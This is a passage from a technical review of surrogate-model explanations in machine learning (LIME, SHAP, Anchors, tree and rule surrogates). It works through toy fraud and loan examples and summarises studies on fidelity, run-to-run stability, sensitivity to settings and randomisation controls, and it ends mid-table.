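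A two-level decision tree reproduces each filter exactly. For the first filter, the tree splits on the home address, returns 0 if that address is unchanged, and otherwise splits on the billing address. The customer can follow the branches to see what result any combination of changes would have produced. But a tree that splits on the billing address first fits equally well, so a reader who assumes the top split is on the most important feature will be wrong.

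Tree-building software can also miss the third filter. It usually adds one split at a time, choosing the one that reduces the error most. Here, splitting on either address leaves an average output of 1/2 in both branches, so the first split doesn't reduce the error. A program that stops when no split reduces the error will return 1/2 for everyone, which is as uninformative as the linear surrogate.

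A linear formula can also represent all three filters if it has a term for the two changes together. With $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the two addresses, the filters are $z_1z_2$, $z_1+z_2-z_1z_2$ and $z_1+z_2-2z_1z_2$. But the number of such terms grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features have 45 pairs, which makes 55 bars in total, and few readers can make sense of that many.

### Linear surrogates and the cap on features

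LIME caps the number of features in an explanation at $K$. Suppose a risk score adds 0.2 for one warning sign and 0.1 for each of eight others, and an applicant has all nine. If each sign is present in half of the altered inputs, independently of the rest, a linear surrogate with nine features is exact. With $K=5$, the explanation includes the largest effect and four of the eight smaller ones. The missing four account for 0.4 of the applicant's total of 1.0. Since the eight signs have equal effects, which four appear depends only on sampling noise, and a second run may list different ones.

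The shorter surrogate has an $R^2$ of 2/3, the same as the surrogates for the first two fraud filters. In the risk score, the misfit comes from missing features and a larger $K$ removes it, whereas no value of $K$ helps with the fraud filters because the formula already contains every feature. A practitioner who sees only a mediocre $R^2$ can't tell which problem to fix.

When features are correlated, a cap can also change the bars that remain. If applicants' salaries and savings tend to rise together and the cap leaves only salary in the surrogate, salary's coefficient will absorb part of the effect of savings. A reader would then credit salary with influence that the target model gives to savings.

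A linear model can account for joint effects if they are built into its features. Sokol and Flach describe RuleFit, a 2008 method that trains a random forest, extracts rules from the trees and uses each rule as an on/off feature in a linear model. For the filter that needs both changes, a column for "both addresses changed" would get a coefficient of 1 and the separate addresses would get zero. The explanation is still a bar chart, but a bar can now represent a combination of features.

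### When a straight line suits the case

For some predictions, several straight lines describe the target model equally well but contradict one another. Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2022) illustrate this in *When Should We Use Linear Explanations?* with a dataset of interlocking half-moons. Around one point, the other class lay in three separate clusters. A linear surrogate centred on one cluster gave the first feature a score of 0.79, while one centred on another gave it −0.53. Both surrogates describe part of the boundary near the explained point, so a reader who saw only one would be misled about the boundary in the other direction.

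Delaunay and colleagues developed a test to detect such cases before the explainer fits a surrogate. Like the method of Laugel and colleagues, it samples around the closest input in the other class. It then checks whether each class forms a single cluster and whether every sampled point has the same class as its nearest neighbour. If the neighbourhood passes both checks, the user gets a linear explanation. Otherwise the user gets a rule or a small decision tree, with examples of changes that would alter the prediction.

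They ran the test on 12 datasets with five kinds of target model and 100 predictions for each combination. How often it rejected a linear explanation depended mostly on the data:

| Dataset | Share of predictions rejected, range over five models |
|---|---|
| Circles (synthetic) | 0–9% |
| Titanic passengers | 0–16% |
| Adult (income) | 25–65% |
| Diabetes | 88–98% |
| Blood | 99–100% |
| Mortality | 100% |

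Fitting a linear surrogate by default is therefore reasonable for some datasets and a poor choice for others. The target model also matters. On the income data, the test rejected 25% of predictions from a voting ensemble and 65% from gradient-boosted trees.

Linear surrogates agreed with the target model on an average of 12 percentage points more of the sampled inputs when the test approved them than when it rejected them. Delaunay and colleagues also trained models on only half the features, so they knew which ones the models could use. For predictions where the test approved a linear surrogate, the surrogate's ranking of features correlated almost perfectly with the model's own.

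However, approved surrogates can still fit poorly. On the income data, they agreed with the five target models on only 33% to 68% of the sampled inputs. On the mortality data, the test rejected every prediction of a neural network, even though the linear surrogate matched the network everywhere. Choosing the form case by case raised agreement by an average of 21 percentage points over always using LIME. Part of this difference may come from the measurement, because each method was scored in the region where it had fitted its own surrogate.

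In one of their examples, a neural network predicted that a 25-year-old man in second class, travelling with one sibling and no children, died on the Titanic. The test rejected a linear surrogate. The rule that replaced it attributed the prediction to "male and no children", and the accompanying examples showed that the network would have predicted survival for a woman, or for a man with two children. This prediction thus resembles the fraud filter that needs both changes, and a linear chart's bars for sex and children could not have shown that either change alone was enough.

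### Trees as local surrogates

*FAT Forensics* (2019), which describes a software toolbox, uses a linear surrogate and a tree surrogate to explain the same data point in the half-moons dataset. The linear surrogate gives a weight for each feature, and the tree gives logical conditions on the features' values. The conditions are easier to check against a case, but they don't show how much each feature contributes.

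*LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) is a tree version of LIME. It uses the same on/off strings but fits a multi-output regression tree, in which every leaf holds a probability for each class. LIME explains each class separately, with its own selection of features. Its chart for "wolf" may therefore include the snow in a photograph while its chart for "husky" omits it, even though any probability "wolf" gains must come from other classes. If LIME did not limit the number of features, the least-squares coefficients for the snow would add up to zero across all classes. LIMEtree avoids such inconsistencies between charts because all classes share the same splits in a single tree.

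A tree surrogate can also be exact. If the replacement for each missing unit is fixed, $d$ units give $2^d$ possible inputs, and a tree with one leaf for each input reproduces the target model's output on all of them. Linear surrogates can't guarantee this. But a photograph with 10 segments may need 1,024 leaves, and a single explanation may need 10 conditions. Sokol and Flach therefore limit the tree's size, which brings back some approximation error. They compared LIMEtree with LIME on images and tables, and found that trees with enough depth followed the classifier's probabilities more closely. Their user study was a pilot with eight participants, too few to establish whether readers understand trees better than bar charts.

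A shallow tree can fit a model poorly even when a linear formula fits it well. Suppose a score is the average of ten independent on/off features, each present half the time. A linear surrogate is exact and shows ten equal bars. A three-level tree uses only three features on any path and has an $R^2$ of 0.3. An exact tree needs all 1,024 leaves, because the score depends on every feature in every case. An applicant who saw the three conditions in the smaller tree's explanation might wrongly conclude that the other seven features didn't matter.

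Trees nevertheless did very well in a June 2026 comparison. In *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene explained four classifiers that detect attacks in network traffic. They replaced LIME's linear regression with a decision tree or a random forest and tried five perturbation distributions. With three of the distributions, the tree-based surrogates reached an $R^2$ of nearly 1, far above the linear surrogate, and repeated runs more often produced the same top features.

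This result is less decisive than it looks, for two reasons. Three of the four target models were built from trees, so the tree surrogates already had the right form. Also, a tree with no size limit can give every altered input its own leaf. Its $R^2$ on those inputs is then 1 regardless of the target model, so a high score means little unless it is measured on inputs that weren't used to fit the tree.

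The random forest has hundreds of trees, too many to read, so Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene suggest examining individual trees or using the forest's importance scores, which record how much each feature's splits reduce the error. In the fraud example, a tree that splits on the home address first gives it 1/3 of the total reduction and the billing address 2/3, whether the filter requires both changes or at least one. For the filter that looks for exactly one change, the shares are 0 and 1. If half of the forest's trees start with each address, the averages are 1/2 and 1/2 for all three filters, so a user who sees only the importance scores can't tell the filters apart, even though the forest fits each one perfectly.

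### Rules and their precision

A rule lists conditions that are enough to secure a prediction. In 2018 the inventors of LIME proposed Anchors, which searches for such a rule around one input. For a rule $A$ that the explained input $x$ satisfies, and an altered input $z$,

$$\text{precision}(A)=P\bigl(f(z)=f(x)\mid z \text{ satisfies } A\bigr),\qquad \text{coverage}(A)=P\bigl(z \text{ satisfies } A\bigr).$$

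Here $f$ returns a class. The user sets a minimum precision, often 0.95, and Anchors looks for the rule with the highest coverage that reaches it. It starts with an empty rule, adds conditions one at a time and estimates the precision of the most promising rules by querying the target model. For the customer who changed both addresses, the candidates are:

| Rule | Precision, both needed | Precision, either suffices | Coverage |
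|---|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| home address changed | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| both addresses changed | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |

Anchors returns the rule "both addresses changed" for the first filter and a rule that mentions only one of the addresses for the second. The two filters therefore get different explanations, although they looked identical in a chart of Shapley values.

The rule for the second filter can also mislead. If the customer is told that the filter raises an alert whenever the home address changes, they may conclude that leaving that address alone would have prevented the alert. It wouldn't have, because the billing address had changed too. An anchor gives a sufficient condition, which readers may easily mistake for a necessary one. An anchor also doesn't describe inputs outside its coverage. A filter that raised an alert when both addresses had changed or neither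 had would get the same rule as the filter that needs both changes.

The perturbation distribution also affects the length of the rule. Suppose the filter needs both changes, but the billing address has changed in 96% of the altered inputs. "Home address changed" then has a precision of 0.96, which meets a threshold of 0.95, so the rule omits the billing address. With a threshold of 0.97, the rule would include it. Delaunay and colleagues point out that Anchors returns a rule even when none can reach the required precision, so a reader needs to see the precision achieved as well as the target.

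LORE, short for local rule-based explanations, addresses the confusion between sufficient and necessary conditions. It creates altered inputs with a genetic algorithm and fits a decision tree to them, as *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) summarises. One rule it takes from the tree is the path that leads to the explained prediction, and the others are the paths to a different prediction that require the fewest changes. The customer would learn that keeping either address would have prevented the alert from the filter that needs both changes, whereas both had to stay the same to prevent an alert from the filter where either change suffices. These suggestions come from the tree, so somebody should test them on the target model before a customer relies on them.

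Developers often prefer shorter rules because they are easier to read. *Enhancing Cost-Sensitive Tree-Based XAI Surrogate Method* (2025) introduces a way of building surrogate trees that produced smaller sets of rules, with shorter rules on average, than other tree-based and rule-based methods. But a shorter set of rules is an improvement only if it follows the target model as closely as the longer one. For example, dropping "and the billing address has changed" from a rule shortens it but makes it wrong for some customers.

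### Curves and piecewise lines

The fraud features were all either on or off, but with numerical features, the surrogate's form also determines which shapes an explanation can show. Suppose a model predicts that a household's electricity use rises by one unit for every degree above or below 18°C, and the explainer spreads its samples evenly from 8 to 28°C. The best-fitting straight line is flat, with a slope of 0 and an $R^2$ of 0, so temperature seems irrelevant.

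An additive surrogate fits a separate curve for each feature and adds the curves together. For electricity use, the temperature curve would be a V with its lowest point at 18 degrees, and the reader could see both where the household falls on it and how the prediction would change if the temperature rose or fell. Like a linear surrogate, though, an additive one cannot represent joint effects. An on/off feature has only two values, so its "curve" is just a bar, and the additive surrogates for the three fraud filters are the same as the linear ones.

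An ordinary regression tree approximates the V with steps and needs 19 leaves to reach an $R^2$ of 0.99. A linear model tree, which has a linear formula in each leaf instead of a constant, needs only one split, at 18 degrees, with a slope of −1 below it and 1 above.

*Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (2020) uses a linear model tree as a local surrogate. The method finds the training rows nearest to the one being explained, generates similar synthetic rows with a neural network and queries the target model for their outputs. It then fits a tree with linear regressions in its leaves for numerical outputs, or logistic regressions for classes. The reader sees the coefficients that apply to the row and the conditions under which they apply. For example, a bar for temperature would be labelled "below 18 degrees".

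That remark is reliable only if the split is accurate. If the tree puts the split at 20 degrees instead of 18, someone looking at a value of 19 will see a negative slope even though the target model's output is rising. Values close to a split therefore deserve particular caution.

### A readable model in place of the deployed one

Some users, such as a bank's risk committee, care less about one decision than about how the target model treats everyone. An analyst can build them a global surrogate by recording the model's outputs on a whole dataset and fitting a small tree or linear formula to those outputs.

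The main danger is that a good overall fit can hide a group for which the surrogate is wrong. Suppose the bank's risk score falls by 0.1 for each unit of income for employed customers and rises by 0.1 for the 2% who are self-employed. Income has the same distribution in both groups, and the score of a customer with average income is the same in both. The best linear surrogate has a slope of 0.98 × (−0.1) + 0.02 × 0.1 = −0.096 and an $R^2$ of 0.92. The committee would conclude that higher income lowers everyone's score, when it raises the scores of the self-employed. Adding a column for self-employment doesn't help. Its coefficient is zero because self-employment changes the effect of income but not the average score.

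Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe the problem as a trade-off between a surrogate's complexity, its fidelity and its coverage, meaning the part of the data it has to describe. Reducing the coverage allows a simpler surrogate, a more faithful one, or both. In the example, separate straight lines fit the self-employed and the employed perfectly, while a single formula for both groups needs an extra term. Poyiadzi and colleagues add that different users will fix different quantities. A regulator may insist on full coverage and accept a longer explanation, while an applicant needs a short one that holds for a single case.

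A global surrogate may miss the part of a complicated model that made it worth using. If the self-employed really become riskier as their income rises, the linear surrogate leaves out exactly what the bank gained by replacing a linear model. *Faithful to What?*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, found this pattern in neural networks that predict numbers. It defines a network's linearity score as the $R^2$ of a linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs. On synthetic and real data, a linear surrogate could closely match a network's outputs yet fail to recover its advantage over simpler models. In several cases, the surrogate predicted the real outcomes less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data. High fidelity therefore doesn't show that a surrogate has captured what the network learned about the outcomes.

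*Explanations Go Linear* (2025) proposes a compromise between global and local surrogates. The method converts each row into new features, using a linear conversion that can differ from row to row. It then fits a single global surrogate to the converted data, whose coefficients can be translated back into scores for the original columns. In the bank example, the converted feature could be income for employed customers and income with its sign reversed for the self-employed. One coefficient of −0.1 would then describe everyone and translate back into the correct slope for each group. However, the reader has to trust the conversion, because an error in it would affect the translated scores without appearing in the surrogate's formula.

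### Models that agree on decisions and differ on reasons

Matching the deployed model's decisions is not enough for a surrogate to explain them. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana B (2026) trained five kinds of classifier on 24 datasets. Four were ensembles of decision trees and one was a linear model, logistic regression. On average, all five assigned the same class to 68.3% of the test rows. For these rows, Thackshanaramana B computed SHAP scores for every model and compared the feature rankings of each pair of models, for a total of 93,510 comparisons.

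The rank correlation was below 0.5, the study's threshold for substantial disagreement, in 35.4% of the comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. On the income data, Thackshanaramana B examined 200 people for whom the logistic regression and XGBoost, one of the ensembles, predicted the same class. XGBoost's most important features were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age.

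The two explanations can both be correct. The models agreed on the class of each selected row, but they could still return different probabilities for it and different classes for other rows, and SHAP uses both. Suppose one fraud filter adds 0.6 for a changed home address and 0.1 for a changed billing address, and another does the reverse. If the bank raises an alert at any score above 0.05, the two filters flag the same customers. Each filter's attributions match the amounts it adds, so the explanations differ even though both are correct. If the filters returned the same number for every possible input, their Shapley values would also match, provided the explainer used the same settings.

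The study may also overstate how much of the disagreement comes from the models' form. Thackshanaramana B explained the ensembles with TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for trees, and the logistic regression with Kernel SHAP, so the explainer changed along with the model. When LIME was used to explain all the models on five of the datasets, the difference in average correlation between tree–tree and tree–linear pairs was 0.08, compared with 0.26 in the main study.

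In a further experiment with identical training data, the correlation was exactly 1 between two XGBoost models with different random seeds, but only 0.37 between XGBoost and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana B considers this the central result. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed would normally produce the same model and therefore a perfect correlation. Neural networks, whose training does depend on the seed, disagreed substantially with one another in 34.4% of comparisons, so models of the same type do not necessarily give the same explanations.

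The findings apply to surrogates only when someone uses one model to explain another. A lender might deploy XGBoost but take the reasons in its refusal letters from a logistic regression that usually reaches the same decision. On the income data, an auditor who relied on the logistic regression would list sex among the deployed model's main reasons, although it would not be among them by XGBoost's own scores. An auditor could also make the opposite mistake and clear a model that does rely on sex.

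The study doesn't show how often this would happen with a proper surrogate. Its logistic regressions were trained on the original outcomes, while a surrogate is trained on the target model's outputs and should match them more closely. But even a surrogate that matches every decision can omit information a user needs. With a cut-off of one half, the linear surrogates for the first two fraud filters reproduce every decision their filters make. The two surrogates have the same coefficients, so a customer who read them could not tell whether leaving one address unchanged would have prevented the alert.

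## Testing a surrogate explanation: fidelity, stability and sensitivity to settings

Practitioners can test a surrogate explanation in three ways. The first test is fidelity. A common measure is the average squared difference between the outputs of the surrogate $g$ and the target model $f$ over inputs drawn from a distribution $\mu$:

$$D_\mu(g,f)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\bigl[(g(X)-f(X))^2\bigr].$$

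The second is stability. If $w_s$ and $w_s'$ are the lists of scores from two runs with the same settings $s$, their average distance $\mathbb{E}\lVert w_s-w_s'\rVert$ measures instability. The third is sensitivity to settings, the distance $\lVert\bar w_s-\bar w_t\rVert$ between the average scores under settings $s$ and $t$. Averaging over many runs keeps random variation out of the comparison.

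An explanation can pass any two of these tests and fail the other.

| Case | Settings compared | Fidelity loss | Instability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud filter that looks for exactly one changed address | LIME with equal weights, Kernel SHAP | 1/4 for LIME, 1/2 for SHAP | 0 | 0 |
| Salary recorded twice | one feature allowed, two allowed | 0 | 4.2 with one feature | 0 |
| Income minus twice the debt | average applicant, approved applicant as baseline | 0 | 0 | 13 |

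Both methods give the fraud filter the same two misleading zeros in every run. In the salary case, a model adds 3 points per unit of yearly salary and 3 per unit of monthly salary, in units that make the two columns identical. A surrogate limited to one column can reproduce the model exactly by giving either column a coefficient of 6, so the column it uses is a matter of chance. In the earlier credit score example, the explanations from the two baselines are both exact and repeatable, but they rank income and debt differently.

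### Fidelity near the explained input

A fidelity loss of 0.004 means little without something to compare it with. Burger divides it by the loss of a simple reference prediction $r$, such as a constant, and calls the result Target-Model Skill:

$$\mathrm{TMS}_\mu(g;r)=1-\frac{D_\mu(g,f)}{D_\mu(r,f)} .$$

A skill of 1 means the surrogate agrees exactly with the target model, and 0 means it does no better than the reference. In the loan case, LIME's surrogate has a weighted loss of 0.0044 and the best constant has 0.06, so the skill is 0.93. A developer might well accept this score, even though the surrogate wrongly implies that the bank would still refuse this applicant if their income were ordinary.

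Burger's experiment shows how an average can hide errors close to the explained input. Burger trained a small neural network on the interlocking half-moons dataset and picked 50 points where the network gave each class a probability of about one half. Burger then drew altered inputs around each point from a normal distribution, fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 of them and tested it on 4,500 others.

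| Distance from the explained point | Share of test inputs | Squared disagreement | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.79 |
| all | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.74 |

The overall loss is about half the loss near the explained point, because few test inputs fall close to it. At the explained points, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. The network's predictions were uncertain there, so an error of that size can make them look fairly certain. Fitting the surrogate to the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions made almost no difference (the loss near the point was 0.1093).

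Burger's design probably exaggerates the gap. All 50 points lay on the decision boundary, where the network's output changes fastest, and the surrogates used no kernel to give nearby inputs more weight. Even so, it is worth measuring any surrogate's error both close to the explained input and across the whole neighbourhood, on inputs that the fit didn't use.

Some of the inputs used to compute a fidelity score may also be impossible. Burger took five numerical columns from the Adult income data: age, education level, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. Adding normally distributed noise to each column separately produced impossible records in 72.9% of draws, and noise that preserved the correlations between columns did so in 73.2%. Most people in the data have neither capital gains nor capital losses, and noise around zero is negative half the time, so at least one of the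 two columns turns negative in about three-quarters of draws. Resampling real records from the neighbourhood never produced an impossible record.

The 73% figure depends on those two columns. With six features, of which only age and working hours were numerical, LIME's own sampler broke a physical rule in just 0.2% of draws. Preserving correlations does help against combinations that are possible but rare. Doing so cut the share of unusual draws from 66.4% to 11.7% for the radius and perimeter of breast tumours, which are almost perfectly correlated. Burger reports these rates separately from fidelity because a surrogate can match the target model closely on impossible records but not on real ones.

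### Variation between runs

In *LIME and Sampling*, Gruber shows that two LIME runs on a wave-shaped model, with the same settings but different random samples, produced completely different lines. Increasing the number of samples made the runs agree. In tests on house prices and bicycle rentals, more samples steadily reduced the variation. Scores varied more for an extreme outlier in the house-price data than for an average case, and explanations of a decision tree varied more than those of a linear regression. Binning, the default in the R version of LIME, was consistently less stable than the other ways of sampling numerical columns.

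Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, propose two measures for repeated runs. The Variables Stability Index records how far the runs select the same features. If $m$ runs each select $p$ features, and $F_a$ is the set selected in run $a$,

$$\mathrm{VSI}=\binom{m}{2}^{-1}\sum_{a<b}\frac{|F_a\cap F_b|}{p}.$$

For the earlier risk score with nine warning signs and a limit of five features, two runs share the largest effect and, on average, two of the four smaller ones. The index is therefore 3/5, or 0.6. Showing all nine bars would raise it, but drawing more samples would not, because the eight smaller effects really are equal.

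Runs can also select the same features but give them different coefficients. The Coefficients Stability Index uses confidence intervals to check whether a feature's coefficients are statistically equal across runs. Wide intervals make differences hard to detect, so imprecise fits can look stable. *OptiLIME* (2020) uses both indices to tune the kernel width.

A high score on either index is not evidence of fidelity. A developer can get perfect agreement between runs by fixing the random seed, but every run then repeats any error caused by that particular sample. Visani and colleagues raise a similar concern about a method that uses nearby training records instead of random samples. The method is stable, but it may approximate the target model badly where there are few records.

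Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, estimate the uncertainty in LIME's scores from a single run. Their method, BayesLIME, uses a Bayesian version of LIME's regression and reports a credible interval for each score, a range that contains the score with a stated probability. They explained one case from the COMPAS data on defendants with 100 altered inputs and again with 2,000. LIME's scores from the two runs contradicted each other. BayesLIME's intervals overlapped so much with 100 inputs that no feature clearly ranked first, but with 2,000 the defendant's sex clearly ranked first.

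They also estimate how many more queries an explanation needs. After $S$ initial queries with an average weighted squared error of $s^2$ and an average weight of $\bar\pi$, the number still needed for 95% intervals is

$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2}-S .$$

Slack and colleagues call $W$ the width of the interval, but in the formula it is the margin on either side of the score. With $S=100$, $s^2=0.04$, $\bar\pi=0.5$ and a margin of 0.05, the explainer needs about 390 more queries. Halving the margin raises that number to almost 1,900.

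These intervals cover only the error from drawing a limited number of altered inputs. Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of inputs grows, the uncertainty about the scores shrinks to zero, but the error from the surrogate's linear form remains. For the filter that looks for exactly one changed address, BayesLIME would eventually give two scores of zero with near certainty. BayesLIME also estimates the remaining error, and a chart should show that estimate beside the intervals.

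### Same fidelity, different reasons

To measure sensitivity to the sampler, Burger trained random forests on six columns of the Adult data and explained 250 predictions, each with six sets of altered inputs. The reference set held real records similar to the explained one. For three other sets, Burger shuffled some or all of the columns in the reference set, which kept each column's values but broke up their combinations. LIME's weights and regression stayed the same throughout.

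| Source of the altered inputs | Top feature differs from reference | Distance between coefficients | Squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real neighbours (reference) | – | – | 0.00642 |
| Real neighbours, drawn again | 8.0% | 0.019 | 0.00642 |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 16.4% | 0.052 | 0.00641 |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 17.6% | 0.048 | 0.00658 |
| All columns shuffled | 20.4% | 0.060 | 0.00656 |
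| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% | 0.247 | 0.01718 |

Shuffling every column changed the top feature for 20.4% of people but barely changed the fidelity. A developer who compared only the losses, 0.00642 and 0.00656, would have no basis for preferring one explanation. Not all of the 20.4% comes from the shuffling, because drawing a second set of real neighbours also changed the top feature in 8.0% of cases. A sensitivity test therefore needs repeated runs with the same settings for comparison.

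LIME's own sampler changed the top feature in nine cases out of ten, and its fidelity was clearly worse. This result is harder to interpret because the sampler differed from the others in several ways: it drew from the whole population instead of the neighbourhood, spread its values more widely and ignored the dependence between columns. Burger also measured fidelity on the 50 most similar real people outside the training data, who resemble the local samples much more than they resemble LIME's samples. This test is sensible for learning how the model treats similar people, but it may put LIME at an unfair disadvantage if the question concerns large hypothetical changes.

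### Controls that expose the method's own contribution

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends an equivalent control for AI: run the whole explanation procedure on copies of the network with random weights. If $T$ measures how well the explanation fits the trained network and $T_b$ how well it fits the $b$-th of $B$ random copies, the p-value is

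$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

Twenty random copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

The paper's own experiments used probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's internal activations. At every layer of the language model BERT, probes identified the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Anyone who compared them only with guessing would have credited BERT's training for accuracy that the randomised copies also gave.

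With feature attributions, a plausible chart for a random network in this control isn't necessarily an error, because the network still computes something and a correct attribution describes what it computes. A chart that stays much the same whether the network is trained or random is a warning sign, because it can't show what the network learned.

Another control removes every real reason to prefer one input over another. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas. With nothing to learn, the models performed at chance level. Over many texts and ten training runs, each position should therefore hold the top-scoring token equally often on average. Kamp and colleagues measured how far the results departed from this even spread using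 the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

On the full stops and commas, the plain gradient method scored 0.53 with BERT and 0.66 with ModernBERT, while LIME scored 0.23 and 0.07. With ModernBERT, the plain gradient method was strongly biased toward the start of the text. Other methods were biased toward particular tokens. Integrated gradients, for example, selected full stops over commas more often than it should have.

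The methods disagreed about the same networks, so at least some of the preferences came from the methods. Others may accurately describe the networks. A network trained on noise may really react more strongly to its first token, and the comparison with an even spread would count that as bias. Two standard tests of faithfulness, which delete either the top token or all the others and record the change in the prediction, gave values near zero for all six methods and did not detect the differences between them.

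Similar preferences appeared on real text. Kamp and colleagues joined three sentences about causes and effects in all six orders and trained the models to recognise causal statements, which they did almost perfectly. Since every sentence appeared equally often in each position, the top token should have been spread evenly across the three. For BERT, it fell disproportionately in the last sentence. For ModernBERT's causal examples, the departure from an even spread was 0.11 with a version of SHAP and only 0.01 with LIME.

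### Whether one method wins throughout

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared the accuracy of five methods on artificial data with a known answer. Each dataset had 20 columns, of which only five or six affected the outcome. Katakam's own method, also called AGOP-IxG, first filters out directions in which gradients across the training data rarely point, then multiplies the network's gradient by the input's distance from the average.

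The first three columns of the table show the rank correlation with the correct scores, where higher is better. The last two come from real data, where nobody knows the correct scores, so Katakam replaced the top-ranked features with their averages, retrained the model and recorded its accuracy. A lower figure means accuracy fell faster, which suggests a better ranking.

| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | Joint effects | Adult income | Card default |
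|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Input × gradient | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |

AGOP-IxG had the highest rank correlation on all three artificial tasks but the lowest on the Adult data, where the methods differed very little. LIME nearly matched it on the linear task but came last on the other two artificial tasks, as expected from a method that uses a linear surrogate.

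The artificial tasks also favour AGOP-IxG in two ways. Katakam defined the correct scores on the nonlinear and joint-effect tasks as gradient times input, which is close to the form of AGOP-IxG's own scores, while SHAP measures something else. The correct scores also came from the formula that generated the data, not from the trained network. On those tasks, the networks fitted noisy training labels perfectly, so they may have relied on some of the irrelevant columns. The test would then penalise a method for correctly reporting that reliance.

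### Averaging and agreement

When no method is clearly best, an analyst might combine them. Averaging repeated runs with the same settings is sound because it reduces random error. The average of 25 runs varies a fifth as much as a single run.

Averaging explanations across settings can produce a result that doesn't describe the model's behaviour at any of those settings. For the curve $x^3-3x$, a narrow neighbourhood gave a slope of −2.25 and a wide one gave 9. From their average, about 3.4, a reader would conclude that a small increase in $x$ raises the output, when it actually lowers the output. LIME's slopes and SHAP's contributions can't be meaningfully averaged either, because they have different units.

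Voting assumes that an outlier is probably wrong. Kamp and colleagues found some support for this. In all six combinations of artificial dataset and model, the method whose position preferences differed most from the others' was also furthest from the even spread. The same was true of token preferences in four of the six. But an outlier is the worst method only if the majority is roughly right, and Katakam calls agreement between methods a circular test of accuracy.

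Methods that share an assumption can agree on a misleading answer. In the earlier example, the model returns $11x_1-10x_2$, both columns record home ownership, and SHAP with population draws gave a homeowner scores of 5.5 and −5. Integrated gradients with the population average as the baseline gives the same scores, and LIME with independently sampled columns gives 11 and −10 at any kernel width. An analyst who sees all three results may feel sure that the second column counts heavily against homeowners, but that isn't true of any real customer. The methods agree because each scores a column as if it could change without the other.

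*BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) builds such agreement into the method. It combines LIME's regression with prior knowledge, for example from another explainer, and reports scores that vary less between runs and depend less on the kernel. Some of this gain comes simply from averaging with a fixed prior. If the prior puts a score at 0.5 and counts as much as the data, two runs that would have given 0.2 and 0.4 give 0.35 and 0.45. The gap halves even if 0.5 is wrong. A prior from independent tests of the model adds information, but one from an explainer that shares LIME's errors makes those errors more stable.

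### Keeping the conclusions that survive

A safer approach is to vary the settings and keep only the conclusions that hold under all of them. Freedman and Toni's *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) gives an example in which this worked. They had language models choose between two options, such as drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, adherence and durability, and name the attribute that mattered most. They then fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices as a global surrogate. The surrogate correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices, but its most influential attribute matched the one the model named only 61.0% of the time. They concluded that the models' choices follow a pattern that the models' stated reasons only partly reflect.

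This conclusion could have depended on the surrogate, so Freedman and Toni tried two more. One let a two-step difference in an attribute, from low to high, count for more or less than twice a one-step difference. The other used a table of every combination of differences. The three surrogates matched between 80.4% and 80.6% of choices and between 60.5% and 61.0% of stated reasons. The general conclusion therefore held, but individual explanations were less stable. The most influential attribute differed in about 4% to 7% of cases, depending on which two surrogates were compared. The check was fairly narrow, because all three surrogates used the same four attributes and the table partly relied on the second surrogate's predictions.

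Freedman and Toni also tested the surrogate's reasons on the language models. In 314 cases where the surrogate and the model's answer pointed to different attributes, they removed one attribute at a time from the description. Removing the surrogate's attribute changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute in the model's answer.

The same approach works for a single decision:

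1. State the question in words, including what the prediction is to be compared with.
2. List the settings that someone could defend for that question before seeing any scores: units, replacements, kernel widths and forms of surrogate.
3. Run every combination, and repeat each one several times to measure the random variation.
4. Report only what holds in all of them, and say which settings change the rest.
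5. Disclose the settings, the fidelity near the explained input and any direct queries to the target model.

In the loan case, suppose we want to know whether income or debt counted more. The median customer and a typical approved applicant both seem defensible as baselines. Substituting the typical approved applicant's income alone lowers the bank's estimate from 0.80 to 0.22, substituting the debt alone lowers it to 0.28, and substituting both lowers it to 0.10.

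| Baseline | Method | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median customer | Kernel SHAP | 0.25 | 0.35 |
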